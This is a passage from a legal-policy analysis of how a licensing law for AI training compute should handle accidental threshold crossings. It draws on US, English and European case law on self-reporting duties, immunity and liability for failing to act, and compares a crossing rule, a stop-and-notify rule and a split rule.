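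A developer whose total rises because an authority reinterprets the counting rule is in much the same position as the fund whose shares rose in price, and the approach in Article 57 would suit both. The developer would add no more training and would make applying for a licence its priority, but it would not have to delete a model that was lawful when it was finished. The comparison is imperfect because a fund's excess may disappear when prices fall, but the developer's will remain until it gets a licence or discards some training.

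Removing the excess once may not be enough. Iran's February shipment cut its stock of heavy water to about 111 tonnes, but the plant kept producing, and by late October the stock was back at 130. The corrective plans for negligent hemp growers are meant to prevent repeat overshoots like this. A compute regulator could similarly require a careless developer to install an automatic stop, keep a second count of the compute used, and report on both for two years. A developer that was negligent three times in five years could lose its permission to train near the threshold.

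None of these corrections can undo what a developer did with the model before discovering the mistake. The developer that learned on day 100 that it had crossed the threshold on day 67 could have used the finished model for a month, perhaps to write code or produce training data for a successor. Returning to an old checkpoint would not remove either. The hemp rules reduce this problem by forbidding growers to harvest before an agent has taken samples. A compute law could likewise require a developer to check its total by both formulas when a run ends, before anyone uses the weights.

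## Requiring a developer to report its own breach

An authority can't order a developer to correct a crossing it doesn't know about, and it will usually have to learn of the crossing from the developer. A developer that reports a model has reached 1.05×10^26 FLOP admits no wrongdoing if the law only requires reporting, but admits a breach if the law forbids training past 10^26 FLOP without a licence. If the breach is also a crime, the government is forcing somebody to supply evidence for a prosecution, and the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars it from compelling people to testify against themselves in criminal cases. American courts have dealt with this conflict mainly in cases about car accidents and oil spills.

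### The driver who did not stop

California required a driver who damaged property in an accident to stop and give the owner a name and address. A driver who left could go to jail for six months. In *California v. Byers* (1971), a U.S. Supreme Court case, prosecutors had charged a driver, Byers, with unsafe overtaking and with failing to stop. Both sides agreed that the overtaking had caused the accident, so by stopping, Byers would have identified himself as the driver who had overtaken unsafely.

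California's highest court thought Byers's fear of prosecution was reasonable. It upheld the statute by barring prosecutors from using what a driver disclosed or any evidence it led them to, and it excused Byers because he could not have foreseen this protection. The US Supreme Court set aside that judgment by five votes to four, without a majority opinion.

Chief Justice Burger wrote for four justices. He considered the statute regulatory, since its purpose was to make drivers pay for damage, and self-reporting was indispensable to that purpose. The statute applied to millions of drivers, not to a "highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities", such as the gamblers whom the Court had excused in 1968 from registering. Being in an accident was not itself a crime. He added that stopping, like standing in a police line-up, was not testimony, and that a name identifies a person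 without implicating them in anything.

Justice Harlan supplied the fifth vote but rejected much of this. He accepted that Byers had faced a real risk of incriminating himself, but upheld the statute because the state wanted the information for a non-criminal purpose, could get it only from drivers, and asked for very little. He also doubted that California's compromise would work, because once a driver had stopped, prosecutors would have to prove that they could have found him without his help, and he thought they seldom could.

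Justice Black, in dissent, replied that Byers would have given the state an essential element of its case. He thought the California compromise would do the state little harm, because it could still make drivers stop and would lose only the use of their disclosures in criminal trials. Justice Brennan, also dissenting, objected to judging drivers as a group. He thought the Court should have asked whether Byers himself faced a substantial risk, as all three California courts had found he did.

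A compute notice easily meets two of Harlan's conditions. Officials want it so that they can assess a model, and they need self-reporting even more than the highway authorities do, because after a car accident the owner of the damaged car may have seen the other driver's number plate. But crossing a licensing threshold without a licence is always an offence, whereas an accident may not involve one. A duty that applied only to unlicensed developers would therefore look rather like the gamblers' registration.

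A legislature could reduce that problem by requiring every developer, licensed or not, to report when a model passes the threshold. The notice would then resemble a tax return. Burger relied on a 1927 case in which the Court held that a bootlegger had to file a return even though his income was illegal. The Court suggested that the bootlegger might have been able to object to particular questions on the form.

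### Companies have no right to silence

Most developers near 10^26 FLOP are companies, and the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. A federal appeals court held that a corporation that had reported its own oil spills could not claim the privilege when the government prosecuted it (Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Allied Towing Corp* (1978)). A company therefore cannot use the privilege to withhold a compute notice, even one that proves its guilt.

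A developer's employees keep their own privilege against self-incrimination, but they cannot use it to withhold the company's records. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that a person who holds company documents must produce them even if they incriminate him, although prosecutors may not use his act of producing them as evidence against him. An engineer at the 50,000-chip developer would therefore have to hand over the job logs, but could decline to explain why she had extended the run if the answer might expose her to prosecution.

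The privilege against self-incrimination also matters much less if the only penalty is a civil fine. The Coast Guard fined a man named Ward for an oil spill he had reported at his own drilling facility. The Supreme Court held that the fine was civil, so requiring the report did not violate the Fifth Amendment, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Ward* (1980). A compute law that imposed only civil fines for crossing the threshold could require a full notice from an individual as well as a company.

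### The duty to report an oil spill

Section 311 of the Clean Water Act is a close model because it requires people to report something the same section prohibits. Anyone in charge of a vessel or facility must notify the government immediately on learning of an unlawful discharge of oil or a hazardous substance. The U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability* makes failing to do so a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. In a criminal case, the government may not use the notice against the "natural person" who was in charge, except to prosecute perjury or a false statement.

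This protection does not cover companies or evidence that investigators find by following up the notice. It also does not prevent civil fines for the spill itself, which can reach $10,000 a day, up to a total of $125,000 in one kind of administrative case.

Until 1990 the statute also barred the use of "information obtained by the exploitation of such notification", and it protected any "person" in charge, a word that can include a company. The government argued in *United States v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1972) that the corporation was not protected. The 1990 amendments settled the point by limiting the protection to natural persons. They also removed the bar on using information derived from a notification and raised the maximum prison term for failing to report from one year to five.

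Suppose a compute law copied the current wording, and an executive signed a notice that a run had passed 10^26 FLOP without a licence. Prosecutors could use the notice against the company but not at a criminal trial of the executive. They could, however, use the notice to demand the run's logs, and then use the logs at the executive's trial. Under the wording before 1990, they probably couldn't have used the logs at that trial either, unless they could show another way to obtain them. The captain of the *Exxon Valdez* spent nine years in court over what counted as another way.

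### *State v. Hazelwood*

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground on Bligh Reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled eleven million gallons of oil. Nineteen minutes after the grounding, its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, radioed the Coast Guard that the ship was "hard aground" and "evidently leaking some oil". A jury later acquitted him of operating the ship while intoxicated but convicted him of negligently discharging oil. He argued that the immunity then in force, which was broader than today's, barred all the evidence against him because it came from his own report.

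Alaska's prosecutors answered with two theories. One was that the evidence had an independent source, because a separate law required Hazelwood to report the grounding. They claimed that only his words about leaking oil were immune and that they could use the rest of the message. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in *State of Alaska v. Hazelwood* (1993) because a spill report is useless without a location, and prosecutors could not divide one short radio message into a protected part and an independent source.

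The other theory was inevitable discovery, under which a court admits tainted evidence if the authorities would certainly have found it lawfully anyway. The intermediate appeals court had refused to apply the doctrine to a promise of immunity and thrown out the conviction. The supreme court disagreed, reasoning that without the doctrine prosecutors would be worse off than if the immunity did not exist. Justice Compton dissented on this point because he thought the state had used an immune report to convict the man who made it, and that guesses about what might otherwise have happened could not remedy that.

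The case went back to the Alaska Court of Appeals, which reviewed the evidence item by item in *Hazelwood v. State* (1996). The Coast Guard had been tracking the tanker, and a traffic controller was already wondering why he had not heard from it. His routine duties would have led him to find the tanker on the reef, so the court admitted most of the evidence and held that the prosecution could proceed.

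The court excluded the evidence of alcohol. The trial judge had found that the Coast Guard would have discovered the wreck by 12:45 a.m., but no procedure required the controller to call the ship by then. If the investigation had started later, the blood and urine samples might have been different or never taken. The court also excluded Hazelwood's statements to investigators, because he knew about the immunity and people talk more freely when they do not fear prosecution.

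Neither exclusion helped Hazelwood. By 1998 the Alaska Supreme Court had ruled that ordinary negligence was enough to convict. In *Hazelwood v. State* (1998), the Alaska Court of Appeals held that the wrongly admitted evidence had made no difference, partly because an Exxon employee testified that Hazelwood had accepted the blame when they spoke. The court upheld a sentence of 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, or 1,000 hours of community work instead, along with $50,000 in restitution.

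The broad immunity did not protect Hazelwood because the Coast Guard was tracking his tanker and would soon have gone looking for it. Outside evidence about a training run is too coarse to reveal a 5% overshoot, so a prosecutor would rarely be able to prove that the authorities would have found it without the developer's notice. The same immunity could therefore protect an AI executive almost completely, including one who had extended the run on purpose.

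That is a good reason to prefer the wording Congress adopted in 1990, which protects what a person says in the notice but lets prosecutors use the logs. The regulator could also require routine reports of every large run's total compute, so that prosecutors could point to an existing procedure that would have revealed the breach.

### European law

The leading European case is *Orkem v Commission*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1989. The European Commission had demanded information from a chemical company while investigating a suspected cartel. The court held that the Commission may compel a company to disclose facts and documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not make it give answers that amount to admitting an infringement that the Commission has to prove itself.

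A company in Europe therefore has a little more protection than one in the United States. A rule could require it to report that a model's cumulative compute was 1.05×10^26 FLOP on a given date, because that is a fact. Requiring the company to say whether its training was unlawful would be harder to defend. *Orkem* concerned questions in an investigation, so applying it to a standing duty to report compute is an inference.

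Individuals have more protection than companies. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had denied a businessman a fair trial by using statements that inspectors had legally compelled him to make. The EU AI Act's existing duty to notify mostly avoids this problem, because passing 10^25 FLOP is lawful.

### Who reports, to whom, and how fast

A notice rule should put the duty on the company and require it to name an officer to sign the notice. If the duty fell on whoever ran the training, as it falls on the person in charge of a ship, a junior engineer could face prison for failing to tell the government about an employer's mistake. The engineer should have to tell the officer instead. The law would also need to treat the company as knowing what its responsible staff know, or the officer could delay the deadline by not asking them.

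A developer should have to notify only one authority, which would pass the notice on. Under section 311 of the Clean Water Act, the federal agency that receives a spill report must immediately tell any state that the spill may affect. If Congress created the duty, a federal office could pass compute notices to California, New York and Illinois in the same way.

The right deadline depends on whether training continues. If the 50,000-chip cluster keeps running, it adds 1.5% of the threshold in 24 hours, 4.5% in 72 hours and 21% in two weeks. If the law requires the developer to stop on discovering the crossing, a later report adds no compute, though somebody may still be using the model. A sensible rule would therefore require a few facts within 24 hours of discovery and the detailed figures within two weeks. EU data-protection law similarly sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data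 breaches and lets organisations supply the details in phases.

Hazelwood's first message took a few seconds and told the Coast Guard where the ship was and that it was leaking. The table gives an equivalent message for the developer whose cloud provider's meter read 5% low. That developer's run ended on day 69, and the developer learned of the fault on day 90.

| What to report | The developer's answer | Due |
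|---|---|---|
| Model and threshold | The model's internal name; 10^26 FLOP | Day 91 |
| Best estimate of the total | 1.03×10^26 FLOP | Day 91 |
| Whether training continues | No, it ended on day 69 | Day 91 |
| Who can use the weights | Nobody since day 90 | Day 91 |
| Date of the crossing | Day 67 | Day 104 |
| Method and uncertainty | Corrected hardware count, within 5% | Day 104 |
| Use of the model since the crossing | Internal coding, days 70 to 90 | Day 104 |
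| Cause | Fault in the provider's meter | Day 104 |

With 5% uncertainty, the true total could be as low as 9.8×10^25, so the developer might not have crossed the threshold. The duty should still apply once the best estimate is above 10^26, because otherwise a developer with poor records could postpone its notice by claiming a wide margin of error. The estimate should have at least three significant figures, rather than the two that Europe asks for, so that a small overshoot is visible.

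The cause of the breach is the most incriminating item on the list, and there is a constitutional reason to leave it out of the first notice. California's hit-and-run statute let drivers who could not find the owner of the property they had damaged leave a note, but the note had to state the circumstances. The Supreme Court expressly declined to rule on that requirement in *Byers*. A compute rule would be safer if the company, which has no privilege against self-incrimination, explained the cause in the second notice and no individual had to write a personal account.

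### Keeping the figures confidential

The total reveals little to a competitor, but the figures used to calculate it can reveal much more. If a rival learned that a run used 9×10^25 FLOP on 30 trillion tokens, it could divide the FLOP by six times the number of tokens and find that the model had 500 billion parameters. If it also learned the number of chips and the length of the run, it could work out the developer's chip utilisation, say 35%, a measure of engineering skill that companies guard.

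The rule should therefore let an authority publish the total compute and the dates, which it could do without much harm, but require it to keep the parameters, token counts and logs secret. US law already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from freedom-of-information requests, and federal employees who leak them can face prosecution. But those protections depend on the security of the agency's computers, so inspectors could read the logs at the developer's office and take away only their conclusions.

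Confidentiality should not stop the authority from sharing the notice with other regulators who need it to do their jobs. It also should not stop the authority from confirming that a developer crossed the threshold, because a company that could keep every crossing secret would have less reason to avoid the next one.

### Does immunity produce more reports?

Alaska's appeals court thought people would be less willing to report a spill if they expected the state to get around the immunity. The state supreme court replied that Congress had not relied on immunity alone, since failing to report a spill was itself a crime. Unreported compute crossings are very hard to trace, and a federal appeals court had pointed out in 1974, in a passage Justice Compton quoted, that people are most tempted to stay silent when the source of a discharge would be hard to trace later.

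Suppose the fine for crossing the threshold without a license is $10 million and an authority has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported crossing. Staying silent then costs an expected $1 million, while reporting costs $10 million. Without leniency, the extra penalty for silence would have to exceed $90 million to make reporting cheaper. If the law instead cut the fine for prompt reporters to less than $1 million, reporting would be cheaper even with no extra penalty. A rule should not depend on executives reporting simply because the law requires it, though many would.

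The best evidence comes from the EPA's Audit Policy, a voluntary programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own environmental violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The study supports using both immunity and enforcement, but the facilities it compares may have differed in other ways, and voluntary disclosure isn't the same as compulsory notice.

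The 1990 changes to section 311 would not settle the question either. Congress reduced the immunity and raised the penalty for failing to report at the same time, so either could have caused a later change in the number of reports. There is no evidence for AI, because none of the AI laws described earlier offers immunity for a compute notice.

On balance, a compute law should give individuals the limited immunity in section 311 and fine companies much less if they report promptly and accurately. An individual or company that makes a false statement should lose that benefit.

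### Passing the notice to other countries

An international agreement that capped training runs would add another step, because other governments would rely on each state to report what its developers had done. Governments have accepted similar duties. The International Health Regulations require a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak or similar event may be an international emergency. A 1986 convention, written after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident whose radiation could reach them.

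A compute agreement needs a self-reporting duty more than the nuclear deal with Iran did. Inspectors could weigh Iran's heavy water themselves, but other governments could not easily detect a small overshoot inside a foreign data centre. If they learned of it months later from a leak, they would probably suspect that the host government had helped to hide it.

The state has its own reasons not to report a crossing, since the developer may be one of its most valuable companies and the report may show that the state failed to enforce the agreement. Its duty to report should therefore be automatic, with a deadline and no discretion to ignore small crossings. The agreement should also provide that an accidental crossing does not by itself entitle the other parties to withdraw if the state reports it promptly and the developer corrects it.

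If the developer and the state each had two weeks to report, the other parties might wait 28 days. In that time, the 500-chip run described earlier would add 4.2×10^23 FLOP, or 42% of MIRI's proposed limit. If each had 24 hours, the run would add 3% of the limit. The state would need to pass on only the total compute, the dates and the steps taken to correct the crossing, so it could meet the shorter deadline without giving foreign governments the developer's logs.

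## Whether the offence should be the crossing or the failure to stop and notify

A law that forbids training past 10^26 FLOP without a licence still has to define the crime. The 50,000-chip developer extended its run on day 60, passed the threshold on day 67, trained until day 70, and may then have told nobody. Legislators could make the crossing itself the crime, or only what the developer did once it knew, or should have known, that it had crossed. They have three main options:

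- Rule A, the crossing rule: a developer commits an offence when it trains a model past 10^26 FLOP without a licence, whatever it knew and however careful it was.
- Rule B, the stop-and-notify rule: crossing is not an offence. A developer whose unlicensed model has crossed commits one if it adds more training, or fails to notify the authority within 24 hours. Both duties begin when the developer learns of the crossing, or when a careful developer would have learned of it, if that is earlier.
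- Rule C, the split rule: a developer that crosses without a licence faces civil consequences even if it was careful. It may have to pay a fine, stop training, and either seal the weights or return to an earlier checkpoint. It commits a crime only if it knows of the crossing and goes on training, or conceals it.

Under a reporting law like the EU AI Act, crossing the threshold is lawful, so the only possible offence is failing to notify. The choice among the three rules matters once a law requires a licence.

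### What writers on AI have proposed

No published work seems to compare these rules for compute thresholds. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) comes closest to the crossing rule. It draws on UK law to argue for strict liability offences for developers whose AI agents cause systemic risks to society, and compares those developers with chemical manufacturers whose products get into waterways. The comparison depends on the chemical having already escaped its maker's control, whereas a model trained with 1.02×10^26 FLOP may still be in storage.

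The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended in 2024 that the US Senate treat AI development as an "abnormally dangerous activity" with strict liability. Strict liability determines who pays for harm and does not create a crime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments authorise developers to train potentially risky frontier systems only if they accept oversight. All three rules assume this kind of licence. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) instead deals with developers who find ways around a threshold.

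Bills are little more help. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* included criminal penalties in its permit system. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which never passed the U.S. Congress, defined a developer as anyone who took steps to start a training run above 10^26 operations. But it let an official forbid only the deployment of a dangerous model, so an accidental crossing would have mattered mainly when the developer wanted to release the model. A U.S. Congress (2025) bill to ban AI trade with China reserved its criminal penalties for people who broke the ban "willfully".

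The argument for any of the three rules therefore has to be built from other law, mainly English and American criminal law.

### A wheel on a policeman's foot

A crime normally requires forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind at the same time. Ziff (1984), in *A Comment on R. v. Miller*, explains that without this requirement an accident could become a crime merely because the person later approved of it. The stop-and-notify rule must therefore apply to something the developer did, or failed to do, after learning of the crossing.

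English judges faced this problem in *Fagan v Commissioner of Metropolitan Police* (1968), reprinted in full in Watson's *Criminal Law (Law Moderations) Preparatory work* (2020), a reading pack for Oxford students. A London constable, David Morris, asked Vincent Fagan to park closer to the kerb, and Fagan drove forward and stopped with a wheel on Morris's foot. When Morris told him, Fagan swore at him and said he could wait. By Morris's account, about 25 seconds passed before Fagan reversed off. The lower court could not tell whether Fagan had driven onto the foot on purpose, but it was sure he had knowingly left the wheel there.

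Two of the three judges upheld Fagan's conviction for assault. Mr Justice James distinguished an act that is complete, though its results may continue, from an act that is still going on. A guilty intention cannot turn a completed accident into an assault, but a continuing act becomes criminal from the moment the person forms that intention. James contrasted Fagan with a motorist who accidentally runs somebody over and then, wanting the victim to suffer, does not help. The motorist's act of driving into the victim is already over by then.

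Mr Justice Bridge dissented. He asked what Fagan had done after the wheel came to rest, and answered "precisely nothing". The car stayed on the foot because of its own weight.

Training a model is a clearer case of a continuing act than the parked car. Every nine seconds the cluster performs another step of 1.5×10^20 FLOP, which adds to the total that the law limits. A defence lawyer could argue that the job runs unattended until it finishes, so the team only allowed it to continue. But the developer has to keep 50,000 working chips assigned to the job, whereas the car's engine was off. If the team learned of the crossing on day 67 and left the job running until day 70, a court that followed either judge could probably treat the continued training as an act.

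The act ends when the run ends on day 70. The model remains above the threshold after that, but in James's terms this is a result of a completed act. *Fagan* therefore does not help to convict a developer that discovers its miscount on day 100 and stays silent.

In the Canadian case *R. v. Salvador* (1981), four men were sailing a yacht with cannabis from Morocco, intending to smuggle it into the United States, when the yacht broke down and drifted into Canadian waters. As Ziff recounts, they argued that importation was complete when the yacht crossed the boundary, and that they had not meant to cross it. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal rejected the argument because importation can continue after the drugs arrive, so the men could be guilty if they gained the required knowledge after the crossing. The parallel is limited because the men had set out to smuggle drugs into some country, whereas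 the developer had set out to stay below the threshold.

### A fire that somebody started by accident

The English case of *Miller* bases liability on a duty to act. James Miller, squatting in an empty house, fell asleep while smoking and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. A jury convicted him of arson. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction by treating everything from lying down with the cigarette to leaving the room as one act.

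The House of Lords reached the same result in *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983), but preferred to ask whether Miller had failed to meet a responsibility. According to *Regina v Miller*, a case summary, Lord Diplock saw no reason why failing to use one's power "to counteract a danger that one has oneself created" should be excluded from criminal liability. The person must still have the state of mind that the offence requires. Reasonable steps, such as calling the fire brigade, would have been enough, and Diplock did not expect anyone to guarantee that no damage would follow.

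This fits the stop-and-notify rule well. The developer created the situation, however innocently, and can deal with it by saving a checkpoint, ending the job and sending a notice. The rule also covers a developer that discovers its miscount on day 100, since the duty to act applies even if the run has ended.

*Miller* also raises the question of how quickly a person must act. Ziff describes an earlier English case, *Green v. Cross* (1910), in which a farmer's trap for vermin caught a dog. The farmer went to ask whether it belonged to a neighbour, did some chores, and only then told the police, who released it after about two hours. The court ordered a new trial for cruelty because the farmer had a duty to act once he knew, though whether he had acted promptly enough was a matter of degree. A compute law should leave less room for argument. Stopping a run takes minutes, so a developer could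 reasonably have a few hours to confirm the figure. The cluster would add about 6×10^22 FLOP, or 0.06% of the threshold, in each of those hours.

The analogy's weakness is that a smouldering mattress is plainly dangerous, but a small overshoot is not. A court is unlikely to find that a model became dangerous at exactly 10^26 FLOP and infer a duty to stop from that, so the legislature would have to write the duty into the statute.

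American drafting supports the same conclusion. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, allows a conviction for a failure to act only if the offence expressly covers the failure or another law imposes the duty to act. New Jersey has an offence that expressly covers a failure to act. According to New Jersey Courts' *Failure to Control or Report a Dangerous Fire* (2003), a person commits a crime by failing either to take reasonable measures against a fire, when he can do so without substantial risk to himself, or to raise the alarm promptly. He must know that the fire endangers life or a substantial amount of property. The offence covers a fire that he started "albeit lawfully".

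### Should a careful developer have known?

New Jersey requires knowledge. The stop-and-notify rule also covers a developer that did not know of the crossing but would have known if it had been careful.

Similarly, under the Florida Senate's *Failure to control or report dangerous fire*, it is enough that the person "has reasonable grounds to believe" that the fire endangers somebody. The maximum penalties differ accordingly, at 18 months in prison for New Jersey's crime and 60 days in jail for Florida's misdemeanour. English law has also extended Miller's responsibility in this way for one very serious crime, manslaughter by gross negligence. Inner Temple Library's *Regina v Evans (Gemma)* (2009) reports that, for this crime, a duty to save somebody's life normally arises when a person has helped to create a danger that he knew, "or ought to have known", had become life-threatening.

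Ziff warned that a duty to take reasonable steps, judged objectively, could turn arson from a crime of intention or recklessness into one of carelessness. He wanted defendants to remain free to argue that they honestly did not foresee the harm or honestly thought they had done enough. A developer could argue the same about its compute total, but under the stop-and-notify rule it would lose if a careful developer would have foreseen the overrun or done more to prevent it.

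How often prosecutions for crossing the threshold would succeed depends on what "careful" means. Under the *Model Penal Code*, criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. A team that extended a $144 million run without doing the one multiplication needed to check its total compute might well be negligent by that test, but a team that trusted a cloud provider's faulty meter would not. A statute could make the standard easier to apply by listing what a careful developer does, such as recalculating the total whenever somebody changes the final step and counting the compute a model uses to generate its attempts in reinforcement learning.

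### When keeping the weights becomes an act

The law on possession offers a third way to hold a developer liable after its run has ended. A person who finds drugs that somebody hid in his bag has not done anything yet, but he can't keep them indefinitely. Section 2.01(4) of the *Model Penal Code* treats possession as an act if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it "for a sufficient period to have been able to terminate his possession". The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of terms* gives a similar rule for New York.

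Suppose a compute law also forbade holding an unlicensed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a developer learned on day 100 that its stored model was over the threshold, the possession rule probably would not give it time to get rid of the weights. The developer knowingly created the weights and has known all along that it controls them, even though it did not know how much compute had gone into them. The commentary to *HRS 0702 0202*, Hawaii's version of the rule, explains that the "thing possessed" is the physical object, and that knowledge of its qualities is a separate question about the defendant's state of mind.

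If the statute required only possession of the weights, the developer would have been committing the offence since the run ended, a month before it found the miscount. To protect an honest developer, the statute would have to require that the developer knew the model's total exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and start the period for ending possession when the developer learned this.

Legislators would also have to decide how a company ends its possession of a model. The law should accept sealing, because deletion has the drawbacks described earlier. An engineer can move the main copy in minutes, but finding copies on research clusters and in backups could take several days, so the developer would need more time to seal a model than to stop a run.

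### Fair notice of the duty

Punishing someone for failing to act raises a constitutional question in the United States, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Lambert v. California* (1957). A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police, and treated each day without registration as a separate offence. Lambert had a forgery conviction and had lived in the city for more than seven years. After arresting her on suspicion of another offence, the authorities charged her with failing to register. The trial court refused to hear evidence that she did not know about the duty, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

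The Supreme Court reversed Lambert's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Douglas accepted that legislatures may create crimes that do not require knowledge or carelessness, which supports the crossing rule. But Lambert's conduct had been "wholly passive", and living in a city would not prompt anyone to ask about registration. The state had to prove that she knew of the duty, or probably knew, and then failed to comply.

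In Lambert v. California, Justice Douglas distinguished the ordinance at issue from registration laws that resemble business licensing, and a compute law would be one of those. A company that spends $144 million on a training run can be expected to ask whether it needs a licence. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, thought the Constitution drew no line between doing and not doing, and predicted that the ruling would remain an isolated exception. He was largely right, as courts have seldom applied it since.

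A developer would come closest to Lambert's position if its total crossed the threshold without any further training. For example, an agency might lower the threshold from 10^26 to 5×10^25 FLOP after the developer had finished a model at 9×10^25. The developer would have done nothing since finishing the model except keep it. If the law made holding such a model a crime from the day of the change, the developer could argue that it had no opportunity to comply, which was Douglas's concern. The stop-and-notify rule would give it that opportunity if the statute allowed, say, two weeks from publication of the new threshold.

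*Lambert* concerned ignorance of a legal duty, which differs from ignorance of the compute total. A dispute over what counts toward the total falls between the two. Suppose a developer knows exactly how many operations it used to generate synthetic data, but wrongly believes that they do not count. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake about the meaning of the law that defines an offence is normally no excuse, so the developer has the knowledge the offence requires. The Code does excuse people who prove that they reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turns out to be wrong. Written guidance from the agency would therefore protect the developer, but a reading by the developer's own lawyers would not, however reasonable. Protecting developers who rely on such a reading would require the good-faith rule suggested earlier.

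### Four crossings under three rules

Four crossings show how the rules differ in practice. All involve the 50,000-chip cluster, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a developer without a licence.

In the first case, the developer extends the run by ten days on day 60 and nobody recalculates the total compute. In the second, a developer has a finished model at 9×10^25 FLOP and adds reinforcement learning that uses another 20% of that amount. At the cluster's usual pace, the new stage takes twelve days and crosses the threshold on the seventh day.

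In the third case, the cluster achieves 40% utilisation, but the planning spreadsheet still uses 35%. The model crosses the threshold during day 59. An engineer spots the error the next morning, with one day of the planned run left. By then the spreadsheet shows 8.8×10^25 FLOP, but the true total is 1.01×10^26.

In the last case, nobody finds a miscount until after the run. A developer finishes pretraining at 9×10^25 FLOP on day 60, then trains the model on 3 trillion tokens of its own attempts. The developer records the 9×10^24 FLOP used for learning but forgets the 3×10^24 used to generate the attempts, so its log ends at 9.9×10^25. The true total is 1.02×10^26. An auditor finds the error on day 100.

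| Case | A: crossing rule | B: stop-and-notify rule | C: split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension without a new calculation | Offence on day 67 | Offence from day 67, because a careful developer would have calculated the total | Civil consequences, and a crime only if somebody knew |
| Reinforcement learning added to a finished model | Offence on the stage's seventh day | Offence from that day, for the same reason | Civil consequences, and a crime if those in charge knew the combined total |
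| Utilisation error found on day 60 | Offence on day 59 | Possible offence for a few hours' training, and a clear one if the run continues | Civil consequences, and no crime if it stops and reports |
| Miscount found on day 100 | Offence when the true total crossed | Offence for a late notice, if a careful developer would have counted correctly | Civil consequences, and no crime if it reports |

If somebody had worked out on day 60 that the extension would take the total to 1.05×10^26, the developer would commit a crime under all three rules. But under the crossing rule, the offence would be the same as if nobody had done the calculation, and a judge could treat a developer that knew differently from one that didn't only when setting the penalty.

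The added reinforcement learning is the hardest case to excuse and perhaps the easiest to overlook. A new team may treat it as a separate project and count its compute from zero. The manager who approves it may remember that the company deliberately stopped pretraining at 9×10^25 to avoid needing a licence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. A manager who suspected that the total would pass 10^26 and decided not to ask could therefore commit the crime under the split rule.

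In the utilisation case, the developer must decide whether to finish the last day of training. Under the crossing rule it has already committed the offence and stopping does not remove its liability, so it might think the day is worth the $2.4 million it costs. Under the other two rules, the engineer who found the error has a strong argument for ending the job that morning. A legislature could add a separate offence to the crossing rule for each further day of training, but that would adopt the main feature of the stop-and-notify rule.

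Daily penalties would punish the miscount more heavily than the deliberate extension. If the stop-and-notify rule treated each day as a separate offence, as the Los Angeles ordinance did, the developer that discovered its bookkeeping mistake on day 100 would face about 30 days of penalties for not reporting, while the developer that chose to extend its run and reported on day 71 would face about four. Daily penalties should therefore start only when a developer actually knows of the crossing, with a single, smaller penalty for failing to discover it sooner.

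The developer whose cloud provider's meter read 5% low would be guilty under the crossing rule, unless the law included something like the upset defence. Under the stop-and-notify rule, it would commit no offence if it reported within 24 hours of learning about the fault on day 90. Under the split rule, it would still have to seal the weights or give up some training, even though it had done nothing wrong.

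### The case against punishing the crossing

The main argument for the crossing rule is that it is simple. A prosecutor doesn't have to show what anyone knew, and a developer can't benefit from poor records. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists encouraging vigilance, deterring future offenders and assigning risk in commercial settings among the advantages of strict liability.

But the crossing may be hard to prove. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. If the best estimate of a model's total is 1.03×10^26 FLOP, with a standard error of 5%, there is more than a one-in-four chance that the true total is below the 10^26 threshold. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an estimate of about 1.13×10^26, so the standard of proof would create a tolerance band that legislators had not approved. In a civil case, where the authority has to show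 only that a crossing was more likely than not, an estimate of 1.03×10^26 would be enough.

Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring the result of a prescribed calculation, rather than the true number of operations, to stay below 10^26.

Another objection is that the crossing rule punishes honest developers. Defenders of the rule can reply that a developer can leave the wide planning margin described earlier. If it wants to plan a run closer to the threshold, it can apply for a licence before starting, in case it needs one. That reply is reasonable unless the licensing office takes months to respond.

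The crossing rule also gives a developer that discovers an accidental crossing a reason to hide it, since reporting it would mean admitting to a completed crime. The reduced fine suggested earlier for prompt notice would help, but the developer would still have a conviction and could lose government contracts as a result. Under the other two rules, a developer that reports promptly usually admits to no crime.

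The *Model Penal Code* offers a compromise. It generally requires a guilty state of mind for a crime, and where another statute imposes absolute liability, it reduces the offence to a "violation", which is punishable by a fine but not prison and carries none of the legal disadvantages of a criminal conviction. Treating the crossing as a violation would be close to the civil half of the split rule, but it would need a separate crime for developers that knowingly continued.

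### What the stop-and-notify rule would let a developer keep

Under the stop-and-notify rule, a company could end up with an unlicensed model and no penalty. It might extend a run to 1.05×10^26 FLOP, discover the total on day 71 and report it the same day. If the court accepted that no careful developer would have found the error sooner, the company could keep using the model. A competitor that had applied for a licence and waited would be worse off.

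The best reply is to add a duty to seal the weights from the time the duty to notify begins until the developer obtains a licence or goes back to a checkpoint below the threshold. This would remove most of what the developer gained.

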